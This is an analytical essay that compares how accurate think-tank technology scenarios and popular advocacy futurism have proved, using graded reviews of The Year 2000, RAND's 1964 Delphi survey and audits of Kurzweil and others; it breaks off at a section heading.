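# How well past technology forecasts held up: descriptive scenarios and advocacy futurism compared

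## The two kinds of forecast and how accuracy can be measured

Technology forecasting means predicting, often decades ahead, what people will be able to build and how it will change their lives. It became an organised profession only after the Second World War, and forecasters have since produced two broad kinds of work. Some write descriptive scenarios, whose stated aim is to describe a possible or likely future without saying what should happen. Others write advocacy futurism, which is meant to win support for a technology, cause or policy, or to warn people into action. Think tanks have produced most of the descriptive scenarios, and popular authors most of the advocacy. Knowing which kind has been more accurate would help readers decide how much weight to give a new scenario, including recent ones about artificial intelligence such as *AI 2027* (2025). No study seems to have set out to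 compare the accuracy of the two kinds, so the comparison has to draw on studies done for other purposes.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has praised one long-range forecast but is much harsher about futurists in general. *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a future society of copied human minds, defends long-range forecasting, and one of its main examples is *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. In a passage reprinted in the blogger Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016), Hanson called the 1967 book particularly accurate: right on population, 80 per cent correct on computers and communication, and 50 per cent correct on other technology. The usual figure for the book's full list of 100 technologies is about 45 per cent, lower than either of Hanson's technology figures. *On Futurism*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, complains that the futurists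 whom reporters quote have "hijacked the future" for their side in current disputes, and that hardly anyone gets a hearing on the future without status won in another field. Another post, *Beware Futurism As Political Allegory*, suggests why the subject attracts advocates. People seldom have to act on their opinions about the distant future, so those opinions are unstable and easily changed by how someone frames the question.

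Together, the remarks imply that forecasters who only describe the future should be more accurate than those who campaign for a particular one. Alexander doubted even the examples offered as good forecasts. He objected that nearly all of them looked only 10 to 30 years ahead and consisted mostly of simple numerical estimates. The exception was a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins, whom Hanson credited with foreseeing many basic features of society a century later. Alexander went through its 28 predictions and judged only eight even somewhat correct. Watkins had also expected people to exterminate all insects and to drop C, X and Q from the alphabet. Two careful readers reached opposite verdicts on the same short article, which is a reason to define what counts as descriptive and what counts as accurate before comparing forecasts.

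### Where the two traditions came from

Scenario writing began in military planning. RAND, the research arm of the US Air Force, had to think about weapons that would take many years to build and a kind of war nobody had fought. Kahn, a physicist there, wrote what David Rejeski and Robert Olson's *Has Futurism Failed?* calls plausible stories of the future, which confronted military planners with the possible outcomes of their decisions. In 1964 two other RAND researchers, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, tried a different method, the Delphi survey. They sent experts anonymous questionnaires asking how probable certain developments were, such as mining on the moon or chemical control of ageing, and when to expect them. They then reported the majority view back and invited everyone to revise their answers. The historian Jenny Andersson (2012), in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for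 the World*, criticises the method for equating convergence of opinion with accuracy. A quarter of the experts rated nuclear war highly probable. Helmer nonetheless believed that the new science would let people handle social and political problems as confidently as those of physics.

Kahn left to co-found the Hudson Institute in 1961, and *The Year 2000* grew out of five years of the institute's work. Meanwhile, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up a Commission on the Year 2000 under the sociologist Daniel Bell, with Kahn as a member. The New York Review of Books remarked that three-quarters of the contributors to the commission's first report were social or natural scientists, and none were engineers or businessmen. In the late 1960s, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell took up Kahn's scenarios and, according to Rejeski and Olson, diversified the firm's sources of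 oil before the embargo of 1973–74 as a result. This was a success of preparation, since Shell's planners had not tried to predict which future would arrive.

The popular tradition has no comparable institution behind it. Arthur C. Clarke, the science-fiction writer, set out what physics would permit in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). Paul Ehrlich, a biologist, warned of famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968). Alvin Toffler's best-seller *Future Shock* (1970) argued that people were suffering from too much change in too short a time. Slaughter (2001) lists his remedies, which include counselling, halfway houses, "enclaves of the past" and a rebuilt school system. Later authors promoted particular technologies. The physicist Gerard O'Neill argued for space colonies in *The High Frontier* (1976), and the engineer Eric Drexler wrote *Engines of Creation* (1986) about machines that would assemble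 goods atom by atom. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a timetable for computers overtaking human intelligence.

The two kinds of forecaster published together. Toffler's anthology *The Futurists* (1972) includes Kahn and Wiener's "The use of scenarios" alongside Clarke's "Hazards of prophecy", Ehrlich's "Eco-catastrophe!" and Toffler's own "The strategy of social futurism". In his introduction, which Dreaming Up's *Fred Polak* (2018) quotes, Toffler wrote that the purpose was to "humanize the future". He also maintained there that futurists, unlike astrologers, do not set out to predict. Andersson calls this "not entirely truthful", because researchers at RAND had been attempting prediction since the war years.

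### Three tests for sorting a book

A forecaster's declared purpose is a less reliable way to classify a forecast than it seems. Kahn and Wiener wrote that *The Year 2000* was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, but Luke Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) found hundreds of statements in it that read most naturally as predictions. Such a disclaimer also benefits the forecaster. In the proceedings of Bell's commission, *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), Kahn remarks that someone who describes the future wrongly bears less responsibility than someone who recommended a policy.

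The same proceedings contain an example of how the two activities differ and how easily a forecaster can move from one to the other. The oceanographer Roger Revelle distinguished three levels of forecasting and applied them to carbon dioxide. First, he extended the trend and expected the air in 2000 to hold about 25 per cent more of the gas than in 1900, which it did. Second, he used hypotheses about cause and effect to estimate that the resulting warming would be between a few tenths of a degree and three or four degrees. Third, he asked what climate people might want and what they would have to invent to keep it. A detailed scenario at this third level is prescriptive, meaning that its authors recommend it. Only the factual claims that come with the recommendation can be graded as true or false.

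A second way to sort books is by the author's stake. An interested forecaster is one who gains in money, standing or cause if people believe the forecast. Think-tank authors can be interested too. A writer for UnHerd, in *Will Big AI Save the World* (2025), observes that consultants and professional futurists earn good money from businesses' fear of uncertainty, and the blogger at dw2, in *Getting better at anticipating the future* (2015), counts book sales and keynote invitations among the goals that a memorable forecast can help meet. Kahn also had a cause. In a lecture preserved as American Archive's *Herman Kahn*, he urged his audience to dedicate itself to tripling Latin American income per head by 2000, which he presented as feasible, though he conceded that his studies of the future were not yet good enough to guide foreign policy. Rejeski and Olson note that economists, business leaders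 and politicians were comfortable with Kahn's optimism about growth and mostly rejected the gloomier *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer study for the Club of Rome, a private group worried about the strain on the planet. An audience that shares a forecaster's cause is likely to overlook the forecaster's stake. Hanson has a cause too. Alexander describes his *Age of Em* as partly a "manifesto", because its imagined society runs on the prediction markets that Hanson has spent decades promoting.

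A third test is whether the author presents one future or several. Bell's commission committed itself to "alternative futures", partly because a single projection may be wrong and partly because it may close off better paths. Farsight, the magazine of a futures institute in Copenhagen, goes further and treats any presentation of a single future as flawed. But several futures are harder to grade than one. If an author describes four futures and the third resembles what happened, it is unclear whether the author foresaw anything, unless they rated the third as more likely than the rest.

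The table applies the three tests to eleven works. Its last column is based on what the authors were evidently trying to do, judged from the declared purpose and any remedies or campaigns in the book.

| Work | Declared purpose | Authors' stake | Form | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, *Profiles of the Future* (1962) | Mark the limits of the possible | Campaigner for space travel | One timetable | Advocacy, mild |
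| Gordon and Helmer, RAND Delphi study (1964) | Estimate dates of developments | Standing of their new method | One list, with a spread of dates | Descriptive |
| Kahn and Wiener, *The Year 2000* (1967) | Offer a framework for speculation | Institute's reputation; Kahn's support for growth | Main projection with variants; one list of 100 technologies | Descriptive, disputed on stake |
| Ehrlich, *The Population Bomb* (1968) | Warn and prompt action | Campaigner for population control | Several scenarios, plus flat forecasts of famine | Advocacy |
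| Toffler, *Future Shock* (1970) | Warn, and help people cope | Popular author and lecturer | One | Advocacy |
| *The Limits to Growth* (1972) | Explore the results of growth | Sponsor with a cause | Several computer runs | Disputed |
| Bell, *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973) | Social forecasting | Academic standing | One broad trend | Descriptive |
| O'Neill, *The High Frontier* (1976) | Make the case for space colonies | Sought support for the project | One | Advocacy |
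| *The Global 2000 Report* (1980) | Project probable changes for the US president | Government agencies with policies to defend | One, assuming unchanged policy | Descriptive, disputed on stake |
| Drexler, *Engines of Creation* (1986) | Explain nanotechnology and prepare people for it | Co-founder of an institute for the subject | One technology, with good and bad outcomes | Advocacy |
| Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | Say what will happen, and when | Founder of AI companies | One, by decade | Advocacy, disputed on purpose |

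Few rows fall into the same kind on every test. Ehrlich used several scenarios, the form think tanks favour, to campaign. Bell, who had the least at stake of any author on the list, described a single trend. Judged only by declared purpose, Kurzweil would count as a plainer forecaster than Kahn, who denied that he was forecasting at all. So a finding about the two kinds deserves trust only if it still holds when Kahn, Kurzweil and *The Limits to Growth* are switched to the other kind.

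### Scoring a forecast

Before anyone can score a prediction it has to be gradeable, meaning specific enough, with a date, that a later reader can say whether it came true. "Computers will transform the office" fails; "by 1995 most American offices will own a computer" passes. (The examples from here on are invented.)

The hit rate is the share of gradeable predictions that came true by the stated date. Suppose a book contains 40 predictions, of which 30 are gradeable, and 18 of those come true. Its hit rate is 18 out of 30, or 60 per cent. A grader who counted the ten vague predictions as failures would report 45 per cent.

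The difficulty of a prediction is how easily it could have been wrong. Suppose two people in 1970 predict the world's population in 2000. One says it will be larger than in 1970, and the other says it will be between 6.0 and 6.2 billion. Both are right, so each scores one hit out of one, even though the second prediction was much more difficult.

To measure how difficult a forecast was, a grader needs a baseline prediction from a simple rule or an informed person of the time. Suppose a battery costs $100 and its price has been falling by 7 per cent a year. A forecaster predicts a price of $60 in ten years, and the true price is $50. Extending the trend would have given about $48, so the forecaster did worse than the simple rule.

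Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the predictions come true. If someone makes 20 predictions at 90 per cent confidence, about 18 should come true. If only 12 do, the forecaster was overconfident. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

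The Brier score rewards confidence in the right places. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. The forecaster in the rainy town who gives the same probability every day scores 0.21. One who says 90 per cent before every wet day and 10 per cent before every dry day scores 0.01. Saying 50 per cent every time always scores 0.25.

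These measures show why a hit rate alone cannot rank two books. Imagine that each makes ten predictions, and that nine of Book A's come true and four of Book B's. Suppose also that engineers at the time of publication would have picked the same nine winners from A's list, but would have expected only one of B's four. A's readers learned nothing that an engineer could not have told them, while B's learned of three developments that engineers did not expect. But six of B's predictions failed, and the engineers would have doubted all six, so whether B is the better guide depends on how sure its author was. With the same four hits, B's Brier score would be a poor 0.54 if the author had given every prediction a 95 per cent chance, but 0.24 at 40 per cent each. That is slightly better than the 0.25 the engineers would score by giving their one favourite 90 per cent and the rest 10 per cent.

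Most of the older books state no probabilities, so graders cannot compute a Brier score and must rely on hit rates and whatever baseline they can reconstruct. Kahn and Wiener came closer than most to stating probabilities when they remarked in passing on how many of their 100 technologies they would endorse, but Muehlhauser notes that nobody polled other experts on the same list in 1967.

Some forecasts are self-altering, meaning they help bring about or prevent what they predict, and this affects the measured accuracy of the two kinds unequally. Fred Iklé raised the problem at Bell's commission. A central banker who predicts a falling market may cause the fall, and a warning of a population explosion may set people to work preventing it. A warning that prevents what it predicts is scored as a miss. Advocates write most of the warnings, so a plain hit rate may understate their foresight.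 But the same argument can be used to excuse a warning that was simply wrong, so graders should ask for evidence that somebody acted on the warning.

The other problem is that the forecasts that survive for grading may be a biased sample. Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's advice not to judge past thinkers only by those who became famous for getting big things right. Fame can also bias the sample towards bad forecasts. In December 1999, Hanson's *Futurism not so hard afterall?* observed that newspaper editors seeking predictions for the new millennium had mostly asked celebrities from technical fields and science-fiction writers, few of whom had thought hard about the future. He suspected that the foolish forecasts people like to quote from earlier decades came from writers chosen in the same way.

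## Think-tank forecasts graded item by item

Among think-tank forecasts, *The Year 2000* seems to have had the most careful grading, partly because it lists 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener called "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges rate each item independently. The judges had industrial and academic backgrounds and knew a range of scientific fields. They used a five-point scale: 1 for a "truly remarkable" prediction that had come true, 2 for a good prediction that had come true, 3 for one that had not happened yet but might, 4 for one that was just wrong, and 5 if the judge could not imagine what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 passed.

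The four best-rated items were cheap, high-capacity communication at every distance (with satellites, lasers and "light pipes" suggested as possible means), pervasive use of computers in business, direct broadcasts from satellites to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. The four worst were human hibernation for months or years, human hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for uses such as mining and power generation, and cheap ground-based defence against ballistic missiles. Kahn had made his name in a field close to nuclear weapons and missile defence, but his expertise did not prevent the last two errors.

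The pass mark was strict enough that an item failed if seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, for an average of 2.125. So 45 per cent is probably lower than the share of items that most judges thought had come true. The judges also differed greatly in how many items they accepted. Muehlhauser notes that they agreed most on plainly worded items, such as satellite broadcasting, and least on ambiguous ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

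Albright also sorted the items into nine fields, and judged about 80 per cent of those in computers and communication correct, but less than about 50 per cent in each of the others. The Bell Labs summary of the study, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), lists the other eight fields as infrastructure and transport, health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle.

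Hanson's figure of "50 per cent correct" for other technology is therefore an upper limit presented as an estimate. If computers and communication made up 15 of the 100 items, they accounted for about 12 of the 45 hits, which leaves 33 hits among the other 85 items, or 39 per cent. The figure would be 41 per cent if that field had 10 items and 36 per cent if it had 20. Hanson was right about computers, but the figure for everything else was about ten points too high.

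### Why computing went better

Albright's explanation is that capabilities in computing and communication were already rising steadily in 1967 while costs fell, and that each fall in cost made new uses affordable and brought more people into the work. He advises forecasters to look for trends of that kind. If he is right, the 80 per cent is less impressive, since anyone who extended the same trends in 1967 might have scored nearly as well.

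The economist John Kay independently reached a similar conclusion in *The future is not what it used to be*, after finding a copy of the forecasts in the late 1990s. He credited the Hudson Institute with foreseeing instant credit and banking systems, fax machines and something like the mobile phone. Even in electronics, it missed miniaturisation and so expected people to use terminals connected to a huge central computer. Outside electronics, he found very few correct forecasts. People did not travel by personal flying platform or giant supersonic jet, live in undersea colonies or have programmed dreams, and the world still got most of its power from fossil fuels.

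Kay's diagnosis complicates Albright's advice. Kay thought the institute had projected the historic pace of change forward in every field, and so had forecast far too much progress in materials, transport, pharmacology and daily life, and too little in electronics. Transport also had a long and impressive trend behind it in 1967, since someone born in 1860 could have seen cars and aircraft replace horses. Extending trends therefore gave good forecasts in one field and bad ones in several others, and a forecaster still had to judge which trends would last. Albright's test, whether falling costs open up new uses, is a sensible way to judge, but he derived it after the results were in.

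An amateur regrading of the book's predictions produced a much lower score than Albright's. It found 27 hits and 22 partial hits among 135 items, which is 20 per cent, or 28 per cent if a partial hit earns half a point. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of items. The total of 135 matches Kahn and Wiener's main list plus 25 possibilities that they considered less likely and ten that they considered far-out. If all 35 extras failed, the main list would have had 27 full hits, or 49 counting partial ones, and Albright's 45 falls within that range. The regrading also counted half-right predictions separately, whereas Albright's averaging forced each of them to pass or fail.

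### How confident Kahn and Wiener were

A hit rate of 45 per cent would be respectable if the 100 items were long shots, but the authors' only statement of how sure they were is ambiguous. They wrote that for each item one could find a "responsible opinion" that the innovation had a great likelihood of arriving before 2000, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates".

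On one reading, Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to appear. On a weaker reading, they agreed only that 90 to 95 of them had a "great likelihood" of appearing, which Muehlhauser suggests could mean anything from 65 to 90 per cent each. He found it hard to imagine that they expected nearly all of such a radical list to come true, but he preferred the stronger reading because of their second list of 25 less likely items. They called these "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If they thought every item on the main list was more likely than every item on the second, they must have given each of the 100 a probability above 83 per cent.

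That inference puts a lot of weight on a loose phrase. The authors may have meant only that the second list was less likely on the whole, with some overlap between the two. Their denial that they were predicting at all is hard to square with a list headed "very likely", but the Brier score makes it possible to check how much the choice of reading matters. Suppose the authors had the same confidence in every item, and 45 of the 100 came true. At 92.5 per cent confidence, each hit adds (0.925 − 1)², or about 0.006, and each miss adds 0.925², or about 0.856:

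Brier score = 0.45 × 0.006 + 0.55 × 0.856 ≈ 0.47

| Confidence in every item | Where the figure comes from | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | Middle of the authors' "90-95 per cent" | 0.47 |
| 83% | Muehlhauser's argument from the odds | 0.39 |
| 65% | Weakest reading of "great likelihood" | 0.29 |
| 50% | No opinion on any item | 0.25 |

The authors did worse than someone who said 50 per cent each time, however the sentence is read, because with 45 hits any uniform confidence above 50 per cent gives that result. The strict pass mark can't explain the whole difference at 92.5 per cent confidence, since about 71 of the items would have had to come true to match the 0.25 scored by always saying 50 per cent. In computers and communication alone, 92.5 per cent confidence with 80 per cent correct gives a better score of 0.18.

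Muehlhauser compares Kahn and Wiener with untrained people answering medium or hard general-knowledge questions, who are typically right 70 to 80 per cent of the time when they say they are 90 per cent sure. Kahn and Wiener did substantially worse, if they meant the stronger reading. Questions about 33 years of future technology are presumably harder than general-knowledge ones, but a forecaster can allow for that by claiming less confidence.

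### Population, economic growth and daily life

Albright's judges looked only at the list of innovations. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covered a broader sample for the foundation Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts. Mullins and colleagues at an engineering consultancy extracted forecasts on technology, population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources from 16 documents. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period either side of the predicted date, so a 33-year forecast could be off by about ten years. They could verify 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000*, of which 12 (37.5 per cent) succeeded.

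Mullins calculated that random guessing would succeed 21 per cent of the time under the same rule. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, wrote in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he did not find this benchmark convincing. It depends on assumptions about how a guesser would pick dates, and a random date is a poor substitute for what an informed person would have said in 1967.

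Population was the book's strong point, as Hanson claimed. Kahn and Wiener expected about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The graders struggled to check this because they found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only from age 15. The 2000 census implies roughly 225 million, so the forecast was about 3 per cent too high. It was fairly easy to make, because everyone over 33 in 2000 was already alive when the book appeared.

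The book's energy forecast held up badly. It predicted that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The starting figure makes sense only if it refers to nuclear power. In 2000 the European Union's reactors had about a third of the forecast capacity, even though membership had grown from six countries to fifteen.

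Nobody seems to have graded the book's economic growth projections separately. Kay notes that productivity in the United States and most other developed countries rose less in the 25 years or so after 1970 than in the 25 years before, so a forecaster who extended the postwar rate would have overestimated growth. Economic forecasts also had the lowest success rate of any group in Mullins's whole sample, with 17 successes out of 91.

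On social change, the book described a leisure-oriented society with a working year of about 1,100 hours. The average American worked more than 1,800 hours in 2000. Several of the lifestyle innovations that Kay listed as failures also suggest a life of affluence and ease, including controlled relaxation and sleep and harmless ways to overindulge. One item on his list, effective control of appetite and weight, became possible with the new drugs of the 2020s, about two decades after the deadline.

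### RAND's 1964 survey

RAND's Delphi survey is harder to grade because it produced dates. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, approached about 150 people and received answers from 82, of whom 35 worked at RAND and seven were its consultants. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons, and sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart. From the answers they worked out the year by which each panellist gave a development an even chance of happening, then reported the median year and the range that covered the middle half of the panel. For reliable weather forecasts, for example, the median was 1975 and the range 1972 to 1988.

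Forecast dates could change greatly between rounds. The science panel's median for the widespread use of personality-changing drugs was 2050 when the panel first dated the item, 2000 in the next round and 1983 in the last. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question in the meantime, and admitted they could not be certain why the median had moved. They considered the final range narrow enough to treat as a reasonable consensus, though the panel's median had been 2050 a few months earlier.

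Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the results were reliable, and like Kahn they distinguished "forecasting", or mapping possible futures, from "predicting" a single one. They then combined the medians into one picture of the world in 1984 and another of 2000. The 1984 picture included a permanent moon base and astronauts having flown past Mars and Venus, neither of which had happened by then. The 2000 picture included people having landed on Mars, energy from fusion, general immunisation against bacteria and viruses, and a universal language produced by automated communication, none of which had been achieved by that year.

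In *The Delphi Method*, Gordon (2016) reviewed the forecasts himself. He called many of them "on target" and named 13, including organ transplants, automated translation and desalination of sea water. He also named five big misses: fusion, general immunisation, weather control, the landing on Mars and world population. That would give a hit rate of 72 per cent, but Gordon described his review as cursory and chose the items himself. All 13 hits come from the science panel's list of 31 developments, and none from the lists on automation, space or weapons. He also ignored the predicted dates. Some hits were easy, such as the contraceptive pill, which American women had been able to buy since 1960, four years before the survey appeared.

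Mullins applied the 30 per cent rule to the same survey and found 11 successes among 61 forecasts, or 18 per cent. This is below the study's figure for random guessing, but the difference could be due to chance. The programmer Dan Luu, using different rules, gave the popular futurist Patrick Dixon a score of 10 per cent.

Much of the gap between 72 and 18 per cent comes from how the graders treated time. For some items Mullins took the panel's middle range of dates as the forecast, which meant that reliable weather forecasts had to arrive between 1972 and 1988. But that range measures how much the experts disagreed, so a panel in close agreement would have had a very narrow target. The median dates have a similar problem. Each is the date by which the panel gave the development an even chance of arriving, so even a perfectly calibrated panel would see only about half the developments arrive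 by then, and fewer within a short window around the date.

Vague wording also made some forecasts hard to grade. The panel expected a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, and Muehlhauser observes that this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Some forecasts described things that seemed to exist already. The weapons panel expected a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers, and Mullins's team pointed out that the bazooka dated from 1942, but suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast.

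Lenient readings can raise the score. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, an article on RAND's own website, concluded that many of the predictions had come true, but two of the developments she cited differ from what the panel forecast. On the breeding of intelligent animals for low-grade labour, she noted that several militaries were already training marine mammals to detect mines in 1964. On recording information directly in the human brain, she noted that researchers had managed it with mice.

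Population is the forecast that can be compared with a simple extension of past growth, and the panel's figure for 2000 was less accurate than that rule. The panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, about a billion too few, and 8 billion by 2100. Bauman calculated that the second figure was off by about 80 years, since the world already had 7.8 billion people in 2020. Gordon and Helmer noted at the time that the panel was considerably more conservative than a straightforward extension of past growth. The panellists had a plausible reason, since they expected wider acceptance of birth control to slow the increase. But growth of 2 per cent a year, roughly the rate of the early 1960s, would have given about 6.4 billion in 2000, much closer to the true figure of about 6.1 billion.

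The space forecasts bear most directly on the comparison with advocates. Gordon and Helmer found the space panel's ranges remarkably narrow for events within the next 15 years, and attributed this to a firm timetable that the specialists expected to keep. The United States did land on the moon in 1969, but the permanent base and the crewed flights past Mars and Venus did not follow by 1984 as forecast. People who worked on space exploration were forecasting the success of their own programme. The questionnaire was designed to prevent the loudest voices from dominating, as they can in a meeting, but it could not correct for enthusiasm that the whole panel shared. Gordon lists Arthur C. Clarke, who campaigned for space travel, among the respondents. The survey is therefore descriptive in purpose and procedure, but some of its respondents had a stake in what they forecast.

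A later check suggests that the optimism was not limited to RAND. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling asked contributors to a separate Delphi forecast, made in 1969, to review their own predictions. They had been over-optimistic, and many had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Forecasters who grade themselves usually have a reason to be lenient, so their verdict deserves some weight.

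### Why sets of scenarios resist grading

Shell's planners and the US National Intelligence Council, which produces long-term outlooks for the American intelligence agencies, have mostly avoided single forecasts. Shell's scenarios have an excellent reputation, and the Claremont Review of Books credits them with anticipating an oil embargo like that of 1973–74 and, in the early 1980s, the possible demise of the Soviet and other centrally planned economies. But Shell presented these as possibilities within a range, which makes them hard to grade.

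A hypothetical example shows how much the score depends on the counting method. A planner picks two uncertainties, whether oil prices will be high or low and whether governments will regulate more or less, and writes a scenario for each of the four combinations. One of the four must come close to what happens, whatever the planner knows about oil. Counting the best match as a hit gives every such set a perfect score, while counting every scenario as a prediction limits every set to 25 per cent, so neither number measures foresight. If the planner had given the combinations probabilities of, say, 60, 20, 15 and 5 per cent, a grader could reward the set when the most likely one occurred and penalise it when the least likely one did. But planners who want managers to prepare for all four have a reason to leave the probabilities out, because managers who saw them might plan only for the most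 likely scenario.

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* reports, which appear every four years and look 15 to 20 years ahead, mix scenarios with statements about trends. In the introduction to the sixth report, the council's chairman called it "really an invitation" to discuss how the future could unfold and said it offered no definitive answer. Mullins could check only one forecast from the earlier *Global Trends 2015*, a 68-page report published in December 2000, and that forecast failed.

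Its broader statements are hard to grade. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Dangerous World of 2015*, the council expected China and India to become assertive, Russia to continue its decline, and Japan to drop out of the top rank of economic powers. The forecast about China looks right. Japan still had the world's third-largest economy in 2015, so that forecast was wrong unless the top rank includes only two countries. Russia's population was slightly smaller than in 2000, but its economy was much larger and it had recently annexed Crimea, so a grader could defend either verdict.

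Several reviewers have looked back at these reports without counting hits and misses. François and Leprince (2017), two interns at a French military research centre, found in *Retour sur le document de prospective américain Global Trends 2015* that the council had expected terrorists to make growing use of international computer, financial and transport networks, but concluded that it had still underestimated the terrorist threat in the months before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015*, the journalist Kedar Pavgi (2014) asked whether anyone can predict chaos and answered "sort of". Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* (2020) called the council's 2004 report on the world in 2020, which drew on hundreds of experts across five continents, "eerily prescient in some ways, and totally off in others". Without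 a count, these verdicts can't be compared with the 45 per cent that Albright found for *The Year 2000*.

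## Popular futurists' predictions graded one by one

Graders of popular futurists have reported scores from zero to 94 per cent, and they disagree most about Ray Kurzweil. The harshest grader was Luu, a programmer, who gave Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. Luu had been reading forecasts that looked 10 to 50 years ahead and wanted to know which prediction methods had worked in the past. To avoid picking people whose records he already knew, he started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and kept those whose predictions were old enough to check.

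Luu dropped several people from the audit. Stephen Hawking's predictions were mostly too distant to grade and read more like advice, and the writer John Zerzan seemed to Luu to be calling for social change without really trying to predict anything. The audit therefore covers people who combined forecasting with promotion, but not those who mainly campaigned.

Luu counted a prediction as correct only if every part of it, as written, was true by the stated date. He left out ambiguous items and claims that something "may" happen, which nothing could prove wrong. His one leniency was to count predictions that came true for a different reason from the one the futurist gave.

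Under this rule, Dixon's 10 per cent for *Futurewise* (1998) was the best score on the list. Kurzweil got 7 per cent, with four hits among 59 predictions. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 per cent for roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997), the part that Luu read. Kaku had interviewed more than 150 scientists for the book and called Kurzweil's predictions "preposterous", but he too expected raw materials to become cheap and computing to keep improving at its historic pace. Luu mentions that Kaku's score would be 6 per cent with full credit for one prediction he had marked half right. This implies that the half-point was Kaku's entire score, out of about 16 gradeable predictions, and that one more hit would have put him nearly level with Dixon.

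Luu could not score several of the others. He found Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* mostly too vague, but thought Toffler tended to pick out trends that were about to stop, such as the rising speed of travel. One of the book's few concrete claims was that people would colonise the ocean long before 2000. John Naisbitt based *Megatrends* (1982) on counts of newspaper stories, reasoning that because space for news is fixed, a growing subject must push out another. Luu compared the resulting predictions to horoscopes, and the one concrete claim he found was wrong. Yet he thought Naisbitt got the general direction right more often than almost anyone else on the list, for example on the shift from an industrial to an information society.

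The failed forecasts of Gerard O'Neill, the campaigner for space colonies, are more instructive because he had studied earlier forecasters' mistakes. In his book *2081* (1981), he concluded that they had underestimated space travel, and he corrected for it. He predicted that satellites would be beaming power to Earth by 2000 and that by about 2010 there would be many space colonies, with new ones under construction every year. Every one of his predictions that Luu could check was wrong.

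### One big idea, and the people who did better

Luu blames most of the misses on applying one or two big ideas to every subject with only a shallow knowledge of each. Kurzweil's idea was that technology improves exponentially and that the improvement itself speeds up. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year, so a person's remaining years would stop shrinking. It was actually rising by about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and its growth had been steady or slowing for decades. Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. He was roughly right about the price, but people bought mobile phones instead.

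Luu also took a quick, informal look at Paul Ehrlich and other pessimistic futurists, and judged that they had done no better, making the same mistakes in the other direction. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had already reached a similar conclusion about experts with one big idea, but Luu read Tetlock's work only after writing nearly all of his audit.

None of the futurists on the list did well, so Luu looked elsewhere for people who had. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about computing in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years, and scored 4.5 out of 9. Bryan Caplan, an economist who bets on public questions, reports winning all 23 of his bets. Luu's third example was Microsoft's leadership in the 1990s, whose internal memos became public through the court case against the company. Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and their colleagues foresaw that the web browser would become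 a more important platform than any operating system unless Microsoft prevented it, and the company tried to do so but failed.

Luu says he picked these people from memory because they had been right. Their high scores therefore result from how he chose them and can't show that futurists are worse than other forecasters. The selection also weakens his diagnosis. He noticed that the accurate people knew their subjects deeply, but to show that knowledge made them accurate, he would need to count the knowledgeable people who were wrong. He names one, Steve Ballmer, who had information as good as Gates's a decade earlier but said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market. Luu does note that Yegge continued to be right after Luu first noticed him.

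The comparison is uneven in other ways. Yegge and the Microsoft executives made forecasts about computing, which was their own field and also the one in which Albright's judges gave Kahn and Wiener 80 per cent. The Microsoft memos gave no dates, so Luu rated them on their general picture of the future and placed them level with the more generous of Yegge's scores, 7 or 8 out of 9. Toffler's dates were also vague, but Luu gave him no such score. Caplan's perfect record is weak evidence of foresight, because he mostly bets against people who have made rash claims. The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out that Caplan won one bet, that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, by only a month.

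### Kurzweil's 86 per cent and Luu's 7

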